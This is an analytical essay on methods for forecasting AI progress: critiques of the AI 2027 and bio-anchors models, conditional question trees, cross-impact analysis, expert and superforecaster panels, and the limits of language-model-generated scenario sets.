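Past data can't show which curve is right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves predicted that superhuman coding would arrive anywhere from within a year to never. All six were defensible if one accepted certain reasons for ignoring some of the data.

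Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the faster curve in a joint reply, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably takes much less new skill than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. In response, titotal noted that on this curve AI would eventually go from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump. AI speeding up its own development couldn't explain it, because the model counted that separately.

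Models can also disagree about what happens after AI takes over AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden ran their own Monte Carlo simulation and found about a 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating, at least at first. Lifland estimated 38% for a similar question. Davidson and Houlden relied mainly on trends in software efficiency, while the AI Futures Model uses estimates of research taste.

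Changing a model's structure doesn't always change its forecast much. METR's simpler model has eight inputs and uses neither time horizons nor a separate measure of research taste. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. But its author, Thomas Kwa, based it on the AI Futures Model and took the input ranges from educated guesses, other timelines models and conversations. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separately built models would be.

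### A curve that no run had produced

The *AI 2027* website showed a graph of time horizons curving sharply upward. Scott Alexander called a version of it "AI 2027's prediction", and he and Kokotajlo added new AI systems' results to it as weak evidence for the forecast.

But titotal discovered that the curve hadn't come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the simulations used 10%. The graph also left out METR's two earliest data points, which would have made the fit look worse, and showed one AI system with a 30-minute horizon instead of 15 minutes. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. When he compared it with simulated runs that, like the story, reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it wasn't representative.

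This mattered because readers had no way to tell that the new results were being compared with a drawing. A good match between the drawing and a new AI system's time horizon was not evidence that the model was accurate.

Another problem emerged when titotal ran the model backwards. The model implied that help from AI had made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the model's authors had estimated 3 to 30%. This check required no new data, so it was possible before publication.

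Lifland and Kokotajlo apologized for the graph, paid titotal a $500 bounty and dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. They still considered a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a serious possibility, and updated versions of the model gave it a roughly 25 to 40% chance. They also argued that estimating important factors without data was better than leaving them out. Lifland accepted that the model's many freely chosen inputs were a reason to distrust the forecast, and that he had probably tuned them somewhat toward his existing beliefs.

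*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that titotal's critique sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. This objection is fair for some of the individual graphs, since a rough model can still be useful, but it doesn't justify a model that contradicts its authors' own estimate of how much AI has already helped.

### Errors that every run shares

With Lifland's median inputs, the 2025 model with faster-than-exponential growth put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, almost five years earlier than the model that replaced it in December 2025. The AI Futures Project attributes roughly two years of the difference to revised inputs, including slower growth in computing power and staff, and the other three to changes in the equations. The old model left out the computing power needed for experiments and overestimated how much AI would speed up research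 before it could fully automate coding.

Some of that exaggeration came from a bug in the code, and some from an unnoticed assumption that software progress doesn't get harder over time. Every run contained both errors, so running the model more times couldn't have revealed them.

The replacement had a similar gap. Until August 2026, it let AI systems benefit from better algorithms immediately, omitting the time needed to train a new system that used them. Adding that training time made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

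### How the model compares with a weather ensemble

Weather forecasters adjust their ensembles until the spread matches the size of past errors. Nobody has a record of errors in forecasting automated coding, so the spread in the AI Futures Model comes from its authors' judgments. Three of them published forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026, assuming that AI developed as fast as was technically feasible:

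| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These figures combine the model's output with the authors' adjustments. All three authors used the same equations and much the same evidence, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. At most one of those tails can be about the right width, and no track record shows which, if any, is. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a newer update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

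It is also harder to tell whether an Automated Coder exists than whether it has rained. Under the August definition, one exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Each simulation run gives an exact date for this, but no real company is likely to face that choice, so people could disagree for a long time about whether the milestone has been reached.

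Kwa would like to test his simpler model on data from before 2026, but thinks this probably isn't feasible because the model is mainly meant to predict the effect of automating AI research, and there was little automation before 2025. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions examine influential AI models as critically as others examine climate and economic models, and compare their predictions with events as evidence comes in. Forecasters could start by checking predictions of coding uplift and company revenue, which they can measure within a year or two.

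Lifland and Halstead correct the model's output using intuition rather than a long track record. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had similarly moved the previous model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and thought the later date looked better in hindsight. In August 2026, Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because 70% felt too confident.

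Both adjustments are reasonable, but a weather service that changes a 30% forecast to 42% can base the correction on 200 similar days, while Lifland had only one earlier model, whose forecast hadn't yet resolved. The group also keeps changing its equations, so an error in one version may not be a good guide to errors in the next.

### A test from 2020

The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, based on "biological anchors", shows how one badly wrong input can affect a model's results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the model started with the amount of computation in a human brain and estimated how much computing power it would take to train a comparable AI. It then allowed for better algorithms and calculated when someone could afford the training. The median date was around 2050.

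In February 2026, Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing power would get cheaper. But the model assumed algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was 200%. Mainly because algorithms improved faster than the model assumed, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

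Small differences in yearly growth compound. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as a system from 2020. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that takes about 22 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises growth to 8.3-fold and shortens that to 13 years. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes 12 years. When another researcher put the updated growth figures into a later version of Cotra's model, it gave 2030 as the arrival date for AGI. The growth rates are already a useful test of the model's inputs, although that date can't be confirmed yet.

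Cotra had warned that, of her main inputs, she had researched algorithmic progress the least. Her main source found that the computing power needed for an image-recognition task halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by about 68% a year. She expected slower progress toward transformative AI because researchers couldn't yet measure and optimize that goal directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image task was an easy one.

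Alexander considers Cotra's forecast a partial success because correcting one or two inputs makes its date look reasonable. Cotra averaged several estimates of the computing power required, including one based on all the computation done by animals during evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Alexander responds to objections about such estimates by arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counters that averaging reduces random errors but doesn't correct estimates produced by an unsound process, and treats the nematode calculation as a sign that Cotra's process was unsound.

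Both can be right about different parts of the model. Averaging the estimates of required computing power added little error to the forecast date, but it couldn't correct the separate estimate of algorithmic progress.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Cotra for using single values for algorithmic progress and falling computing costs instead of probability distributions. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026. Drawing those inputs at random would have widened the range of dates, but it would have included what happened only if the distributions were wide enough. If Cotra had drawn algorithmic progress from between 10% and 70% a year, no number of runs would have produced a value of 200%.

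## Attaching probabilities to scenarios through linked questions

A timelines model can estimate when AI will automate coding, but not whether a government will then take over an AI company. Written scenarios cover events like that, usually without numbers. Forecasters can combine the two by keeping the scenarios and assigning probabilities to questions whose answers would show which scenario is closer to what is happening.

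### Question clusters

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed attaching probabilities to scenarios through linked questions in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes their complaint that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts are too narrow. For example, someone may know that an AI system has a 70% chance of passing a certain test by December and still not know what that means for the next decade.

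Under their proposal, planners write several contrasting scenarios, then clusters of questions about nearer events. The answers should provide "early, forecastable indications of which envisioned future is likely to emerge", according to a passage quoted in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*. For a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, planners might ask whether AI companies will shrink their engineering teams, how fast their revenue will grow and whether governments will restrict access to the best models.

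Sarma and colleagues suggest similar triggers for governments. They recommend that officials revise any plans that assume AGI is far away if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if they automate more than half of AI research.

### How an answer changes the probabilities

In an invented example, a forecaster has three scenarios for AI progress up to 2035 and one indicator, which is whether a leading AI company halves its engineering staff by the end of 2028. For each scenario, the forecaster estimates how likely the indicator is if that scenario happens, then multiplies by the scenario's probability to get the chance that both happen.

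| Scenario | Probability now | Chance of the indicator in this scenario | Chance of both | Probability if the indicator happens | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 42% |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% | 25% | 48% | 53% |
| Rapid | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 43% | 5% |

There is a 22.5% chance that rapid progress and the indicator both occur, and a 30% chance that the indicator occurs without rapid progress, so the indicator's overall probability is 52.5%. If the indicator occurs, the probability of rapid progress rises from 25% to 43% (22.5 divided by 52.5).

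The forecaster can revise the estimate before 2028. If new evidence raises the probability of the indicator to 80%, the probability of rapid progress becomes 0.8 × 43% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 35%.

The calculation works only if exactly one of the scenarios comes true. The UK government's AI scenarios overlap, so a forecaster would have to decide which one a mixed future belongs to before using them in this table. The scenarios also have to cover every possibility. If that requires a row for "something else", the forecaster has to estimate how likely the indicator is in futures that nobody has described.

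Errors in the third column carry over into the result. If companies were 50% likely to halve their engineering staff even under slow progress, perhaps because of a recession, the indicator should leave the probability of slow progress at 21%, twice the figure in the table.

Using several indicators introduces another problem, because they may not provide separate evidence. A second indicator might have the same chance of happening in each scenario as the first. If the two are independent within each scenario and both happen, the probability of rapid progress rises from 43% to 60%. But if the second is just another report of the same layoffs, the probability should stay at 43%.

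### Conditional trees

Forecasters still need a way to find good indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Tetlock, tested one method between 2022 and 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) starts with the "ultimate question" of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then usually described a path of increasingly serious warning signs at three dates, often 2030, 2050 and 2070. They also estimated how likely extinction would be if each warning sign appeared. This is close to writing a short scenario with a probability attached to every stage. FRI's staff then turned the interview notes into 75 questions with detailed rules for deciding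 the answers.

The researchers scored each question by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction its answer would remove on average. If p is the probability of extinction, a standard measure of uncertainty is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p)

which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. The score is then

share of uncertainty removed = 1 − (average H after the answer) / (H now)

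A question scores zero if neither answer would change the forecaster's mind. It also scores low if the event would change their mind completely but almost certainly won't happen. In the invented example, the indicator would cut the uncertainty about whether progress is rapid from 0.56 to an average of 0.46, so it scores about 19%.

Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the 75 questions and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and the platform questions did much worse.

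| Question | Where it came from | Average uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, does AI unintentionally kill over a million people, with no effective response? | Interviews | 6.3% |
| By 2030, do AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs? | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Does revenue from deep learning double every two years before 2030? | Interviews | 1.7% |
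| Does an AI pass a particular Turing test before 2030? | Platforms | 0.27% |
| A question about language models and chess | Platforms | 0.00% |

For events up to 2030, questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time. For later events, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily have arisen by chance.

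The comparison somewhat favored the interview questions, because the researchers had chosen most of the 13 for scoring well in a quick first round, and the same eight superforecasters rated them both times. The researchers picked two of the 13 at random from the bottom half of the first round, and one of these scored 0.02%, lower than most of the popular questions.

One superforecaster also raised the average for the question about AI shutting people out of banking and voting to 3.6%. That person's answers gave it 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The superforecaster thought the event had only a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Even without the 25%, the interview questions for 2030 would have averaged several times as much as the popular ones.

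The experts and superforecasters mostly valued different questions. Learning that no AGI meeting certain safety criteria exists by 2070 would settle about 15% of the experts' uncertainty but 0.4% of the superforecasters'. The experts gave extinction an average probability of 17%, against 0.25% for the superforecasters. These groups can't show how experts in general differ from superforecasters, because FRI recruited experts who were worried about AI and superforecasters who weren't.

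### Sixteen scenarios from four questions

McCaslin and colleagues also used their questions to build a complete scenario set. Four yes-or-no questions about warning signs have 16 possible combinations of answers, and exactly one combination must come true. Seven superforecasters divided 100% probability among the 16 combinations and estimated the probability of extinction in each. If all four warning signs appeared, their average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before. If none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its previous level.

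Their average probability of extinction was 0.94% in this exercise, nearly four times the earlier figure of 0.25%. Two of the seven had raised their estimates, one from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that either events in the months between the surveys or thinking through the scenarios could explain this. The second explanation would fit Tetlock's finding that experts raised their probabilities after imagining many futures, but two people are too few to tell.

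Many of the forecasters struggled to give consistent answers. Someone might give extinction a 1% chance, a warning sign a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the warning sign appeared. But the last two answers imply at least a 2% chance of extinction (20% × 10%). FRI's survey software detected errors like this and prompted people to revise their answers.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, and the scores measure only how much people expect to change their minds. Once the 2030 questions have answers, FRI could ask the same people for new probabilities of extinction and compare these with their earlier predictions. That would show whether they had anticipated their own reactions, but not whether those reactions were justified. In the meantime, anyone can forecast the ultimate question and four of the indicators in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

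### Cross-impact analysis

Forecasters had been linking probabilities this way since the 1960s. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) recalls developing the approach with Olaf Helmer in 1966, starting with a board game called Future. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to see whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. The events that had happened by the end of the game formed a scenario, sampled at random using Gordon and Helmer's probability estimates.

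In 1968 Gordon and a colleague programmed a computer to play the game many times and count how often each event occurred. This is the procedure Ana used for her 1,000 stories, with many more events.

Cross-impact analysis also checks whether the probabilities fit together. In Gordon's example, one event has a 50% chance and another has a 60% chance. Out of 100 futures, the first happens in 50 and the second in 60, so at least 10 futures must contain both. At most 50 can. If the second event happens, the probability of the first must therefore be between 10/60 and 50/60, or 17% and 83%. In general:

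(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

If an expert says 5%, at least one of their three numbers has to change. Gordon considered this one of the main benefits of the method, because people learn by working out which number was wrong.

The drawback is the number of judgments required. Linking n events in pairs takes n² − n conditional probabilities, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon warned that experts might well fall asleep before they finished. Linking all 75 of FRI's questions to each other would have taken 5,550. FRI avoided most of this work by linking each question only to extinction and asking about combinations of just four.

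Considering events in pairs can also miss important effects that several events have together. A cyberattack and an election might each make a government takeover slightly more likely, while an attack just before an election makes it much more likely. Gordon acknowledged this, and also that nobody had proved that people estimate conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones.

Newer versions of the method need fewer judgments per scenario. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, point out that 11 factors with three outcomes each produce 177,147 scenarios. Their method asks experts how many times more likely one outcome becomes if another occurs. A computer then finds the set of scenario probabilities that best fits these answers, even if some answers conflict.

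They also partly answer Shackle's objection that nobody can list every outcome in advance. If planners think of a new possibility that belongs under an existing outcome, they can split that outcome and keep their earlier judgments. But they would still have to start again for a future that fits none of the existing outcomes.

### A panel that forecasts AI scenarios

FRI also asks people directly about AI scenarios. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a series of monthly surveys that track the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One of its first questions described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030.

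In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also plan and book a family holiday, and household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, develops new cures for cancer and outcompetes any human software engineer. A moderate scenario lies between them.

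FRI asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP* reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, with the average expert giving the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves about half for the moderate one.

The difference can be large. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, so she expects a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Ben is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 26% of panelists to call it rapid. Both give the same answer of 26%, although Ana thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and Ben thinks it has none.

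After readers pointed out the mistake, FRI corrected the wording of its results. It had asked about the panel's future vote so it could score the answers, since people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A survey could avoid the confusion by asking for both the probability of each scenario and the expected vote. Nobody knows how many respondents answered the question they were asked, so the 23% is weak evidence about what experts believe.

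Critics also objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress. Because panelists choose the best match, the three options cover every future, but "slow" has to include a complete standstill. Readers therefore can't get the probability of a standstill from this question.

### Experts and superforecasters

Experts and superforecasters disagree less on LEAP's other questions than they did in the extinction study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups mostly agreed in a survey about AI research, and that experts expected more progress where they differed. By spring 2026, superforecasters were forecasting slightly earlier dates than experts for two major milestones.

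The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

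These AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than the dates by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%).

The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the expected increase had happened with more than seven months left in the year.

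The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey that asked how likely various harms would be under particular AI progress scenarios. Such answers make an indicator more useful because it can then update the chance of a harm without anyone forecasting that harm again. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance if progress is slow, 3% if it is moderate and 10% if it is rapid. With the starting probabilities in the first table, the overall chance is 4.25%, and it rises to 5.8% if the indicator happens.

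### Using a whole story as the condition

At the 2024 workshop that Eli Lifland helped run, participants conditioned their forecasts on another participant's story instead of on a separate question. They re-estimated when superintelligence would arrive, the chance of a good future, and the chance of humans losing control.

This has the advantage of starting from another person's view of how events fit together. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* similarly recommends that one forecaster borrow the structure of another's model and fill in their own probabilities, because correcting a flawed model is easier than building one. But no detailed story will come true exactly, so nobody can score a forecast that depends on one. Participants would first have to pick out the events that matter, as FRI's question writers did.

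A group that later ran a version of the workshop dropped these estimates and thought this improved the session. They instead forecast seven AI benchmarks for January 2025, and afterwards thought that about three would have been enough. This is one group's impression, and they measured enjoyment and usefulness, not accuracy. Still, FRI had a similar problem with its experts, who were much more eager to suggest questions than to estimate their probabilities.

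### Questions that are easy to settle

Making a question precise can remove what made it interesting. One of FRI's experts was worried about AI systems helping to develop AI, or using AI tools to expand their own abilities. The question writers turned this into three tests for 2026, any two of which would count as a yes:

- AI systems alone have written at least three review articles in reasonably prominent academic journals.
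- AI systems alone have written at least three apps in commercial use.
- More than 70% of leading mechanical engineering researchers say they couldn't do their current work without AI.

None of the three measures whether AI is improving AI. The answer could be yes even if it isn't, or no even while AI companies automate much of their own research.

The question about people losing access to banking and voting has a similar weakness. The expert had imagined AI taking away people's control over their lives, followed by an inadequate response. The final question leaves out the response, and it would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems blocked 1% of a country's people from their money for a year. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over suspected financial crime in 2019/20, so a fraud filter that flags too many accounts might come close to meeting that condition.

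Forecasters can allow for a poor indicator if they know it is poor. Suppose the indicator had a 40%, 50% and 60% chance of happening in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, instead of 20%, 50% and 90%. If it happened, the probability of rapid progress would rise only from 25% to 30%. The forecast would still be calibrated, but the indicator would hardly be worth tracking. The forecast can become miscalibrated if people take the 90% estimated for the expert's original worry and apply it to the answer to a much narrower question.

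Interviews do at least draw attention to neglected subjects. Harm from AI made up 7% of the topics on the forecasting platforms and 20% of those from the interviews. Of 31 interview ideas about keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, existing questions mostly or fully covered only two.

Many of FRI's questions preserve the original concern by having a panel of experts decide the answer. Forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the event, as they did in LEAP. Test scores avoid that problem, but Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, because the best systems all score near the top. After that, the scores can't distinguish moderate from rapid progress, and someone has to write new questions and estimate new conditional probabilities.

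## Scenario sets written by language models

Most ways of producing scenarios take a lot of people's time, so sets stay small. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write a thousand scenarios overnight for little money. With 1,000 independent scenarios, the typical sampling error for a 30% event is 1.4 percentage points. But that precision is useful only if the scenarios come from the right distribution.

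### Probabilities of words

A language model writes a story one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. The resulting stories are therefore random draws, unlike most scenarios that people write.

However, a language model samples scenarios using probabilities of text, which it learned from what people have written. People write about events that are frightening, topical or fun. Few would write a story in which a government considers taking over an AI company but doesn't do it. The share of a model's stories that include such a takeover may therefore differ from the probability the same model gives when asked for a forecast.

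*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises another problem. A model has never seen text from the future, so when asked for an article from 2030, it may produce what a person today would write about 2030, or treat the article as fiction. The paper's evidence is anecdotal and comes from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

Users can also change the probabilities through a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 100%. Here is an invented example, in which a model is choosing the verb for "In 2029, the government ... the company":

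| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| regulated | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| sued | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| seized | 2% | 10% | 19% |

At a temperature (T) near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, like a writer who always picks the most likely next event. Changing the temperature moves the share of scenarios with a seizure from 2% to 19%, although the setting has nothing to do with governments. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but they are probabilities of words rather than events.

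### How training narrows the stories

Companies first train a "base" model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training narrows a model's output partly because the people who rate answers prefer familiar text. The paper examines 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct and finds that raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful.

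Suppose post-training rewards typical text with weight α, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its base version. The trained model's probability for an answer is then proportional to

(base probability)^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, only the first factor matters, and it works like lowering the temperature to 1/γ. For example, if a base model writes one of two equally good stories 70% of the time and the other 30%, and γ is 3, the trained model writes them 93% and 7% of the time.

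In this simple case, a user could undo the narrowing by setting T = 3. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that the narrowing in real models can be far too strong to undo this way. They told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 trials. On some tasks the model's first choice was more than a million times as likely as its second. Restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, but the maximum setting was 2.

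When the researchers asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of trials. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of trials. They also followed an open model, OLMo-2, through its training. The average share of misplaced probability was 24% for the base model and rose at every stage of post-training, to 44%.

Yet the same models could describe distributions they failed to sample from. Across five tasks, they misplaced 52% of the probability when asked for one answer at a time, but only 3% when asked for the whole distribution at once. Asking for the distribution helped less on questions from real opinion surveys, where it reduced the error from 46% to 22%.

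If stories follow the same pattern as these answers, a model that gives a takeover a 70% chance could include a takeover in every story. Jang and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o and small open models, so newer models may do better, but *PRISM* (2026) still describes post-trained models as repeating a few familiar outputs.

Small amounts of training text can also have large effects. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) examines why one open model often wrote about a man named Elias and a lighthouse, and traces the pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data. An AI accident or a war could recur across thousands of generated futures for the same reason.

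### Similar answers from different models

Adding stories from a second model may raise the effective number of stories much less than it raises the count, because different models tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times per request, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

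*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes them look alike even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. But neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

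Jiang and colleagues also reported that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found many more than two clusters. Even so, a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

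The river result is still a warning against reading event counts as probabilities. The models did produce the rarer metaphors, but how often those appeared reflected the models' tendencies. This isn't an error for metaphors, which have no correct frequency, but a takeover that appears in 80% of stories may have a true probability of 10%.

### Naming Oscar winners in stories

In 2023, the economists Pham and Cunningham used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data officially ended in September 2021, to predict events of 2022 (*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, 2024). They compared direct questions with requests for stories set in the future, in which characters describe the events as already past, and counted the outcomes in the stories.

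For the 2022 Academy Awards, the direct prompt was a list of the nominees with a question about who was most likely to win. The story prompt was a request for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants, using separate accounts, each entered every prompt 50 times per model, giving 100 runs per prompt for each model.

| Award | Actual winner | GPT-4, direct question | GPT-4, story | GPT-3.5, story |
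|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% | 2% |
| Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% | 80% |
| Supporting actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% | 73% |
| Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% | 0% |

For best actress, GPT-4 named the winner, Jessica Chastain, in 13% of direct answers and 42% of stories.

Part of the improvement came from getting any prediction at all, because a story has to have a winner. When asked directly about best actor, GPT-4 usually named no one or several people. When it named just one, it picked Smith 19 times and Denzel Washington 7 times. For best actress, the story format also changed the favorite from Kristen Stewart to Chastain.

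The share of GPT-3.5's stories in which a nominee won was a poor estimate of that nominee's chance of winning. Its favorites for the four acting awards won in 69 to 83% of the stories, but only two of them won in reality. GPT-4 did much better, but five awards are far too few to test calibration.

GPT-4 may also have seen some of the results. Training on human feedback continues after the cutoff for a model's main training data, and could have introduced facts from 2022. Kotsur's jump from 2% to 100% between two models with the same official cutoff is suspicious, since nobody could have been certain of his win in September 2021. But a model that had memorized the winners should have named Chastain and *CODA* more often. Pham and Cunningham also asked both models for 2022 lottery numbers, the highest-grossing films of early 2022 and that year's college basketball champion, and both failed.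 These checks make it unlikely that facts from 2022 leaked into GPT-4's training on a large scale, but they can't rule out that it had seen a few articles about the Oscars.

The economic forecasts were worse. Both models refused direct requests to predict monthly inflation and unemployment. When the story had an unnamed economist lecture to students, the inflation figures were mostly wrong. When Jerome Powell, chair of the US central bank, gave the figures in a speech, GPT-4's range included consumers' expected inflation in every month, but actual inflation was often an outlier. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the forecasts less accurate.

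The spread was also wrong, because it barely grew for later dates. GPT-4's inflation figures for October 2021, a month after the cutoff, mostly ranged from 2.5 to 6.25%, and the range was about as wide for dates nearly a year ahead. In a good weather ensemble, the members start close together and spread apart as the forecast becomes harder.

### Asking for probabilities as well

If models describe distributions better than they sample from them, users can ask for several answers at once, each with a probability. Zhang and colleagues call this verbalized sampling. In tests of poems, stories and jokes, it produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. The average diversity score for stories rose from 22.2 to 34.7 out of 100. Human raters saw a smaller change, from 2.74 to 3.06 on a four-point scale.

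Some of that gain came from asking for a list. A list of five stories without probabilities scored 29.6. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, and sometimes worse.

More variety also doesn't make the probabilities correct. In *Verbalized Sampling*, a model assigned a probability of 0.12 to a story about a bear who teaches at a woodland school. No detailed story has a 12% chance of being the one written, so the number can at most describe an undefined group of similar stories. A request for five AI futures would have the same problem, so users would need to ask for probabilities of specific outcomes, such as an AI takeover before 2030.

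Researchers have solved a version of this problem for numerical series such as electricity demand. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Samples to Scenarios*, built a model that reads past values and outputs a fixed number of future paths, with probabilities that total 100%. During training, it compares all the paths with what really happened and finds the closest. It then moves that path closer to the truth and adjusts the probabilities using the penalty

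−ln(probability given to the closest path)

The penalty is 0.92 if the closest path had a 40% probability and 0.22 if it had 80%. Over many examples, the average penalty is lowest when each path's assigned probability equals its actual chance of being closest. The model had the best result in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five datasets with two measures each.

This works because there are many past examples with known outcomes and researchers can calculate which path was closest to what happened, neither of which is true for stories about AI in 2035.

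Another option is to have the model estimate the probabilities and use random draws to decide the outcomes. Someone could ask the model for the chance of a takeover in the next year of a story, draw a genuinely random number to decide whether one happens, have the model write that year, and repeat. Ana drew her stories this way, but used her own beliefs instead of a language model's forecasts. This method avoids the narrowing, but small errors accumulate. If the model gives an event a 5% chance each year and the right figure is 2%, the event will appear in about 40% of ten-year stories instead of about 18%.

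### AI in forecasting tournaments

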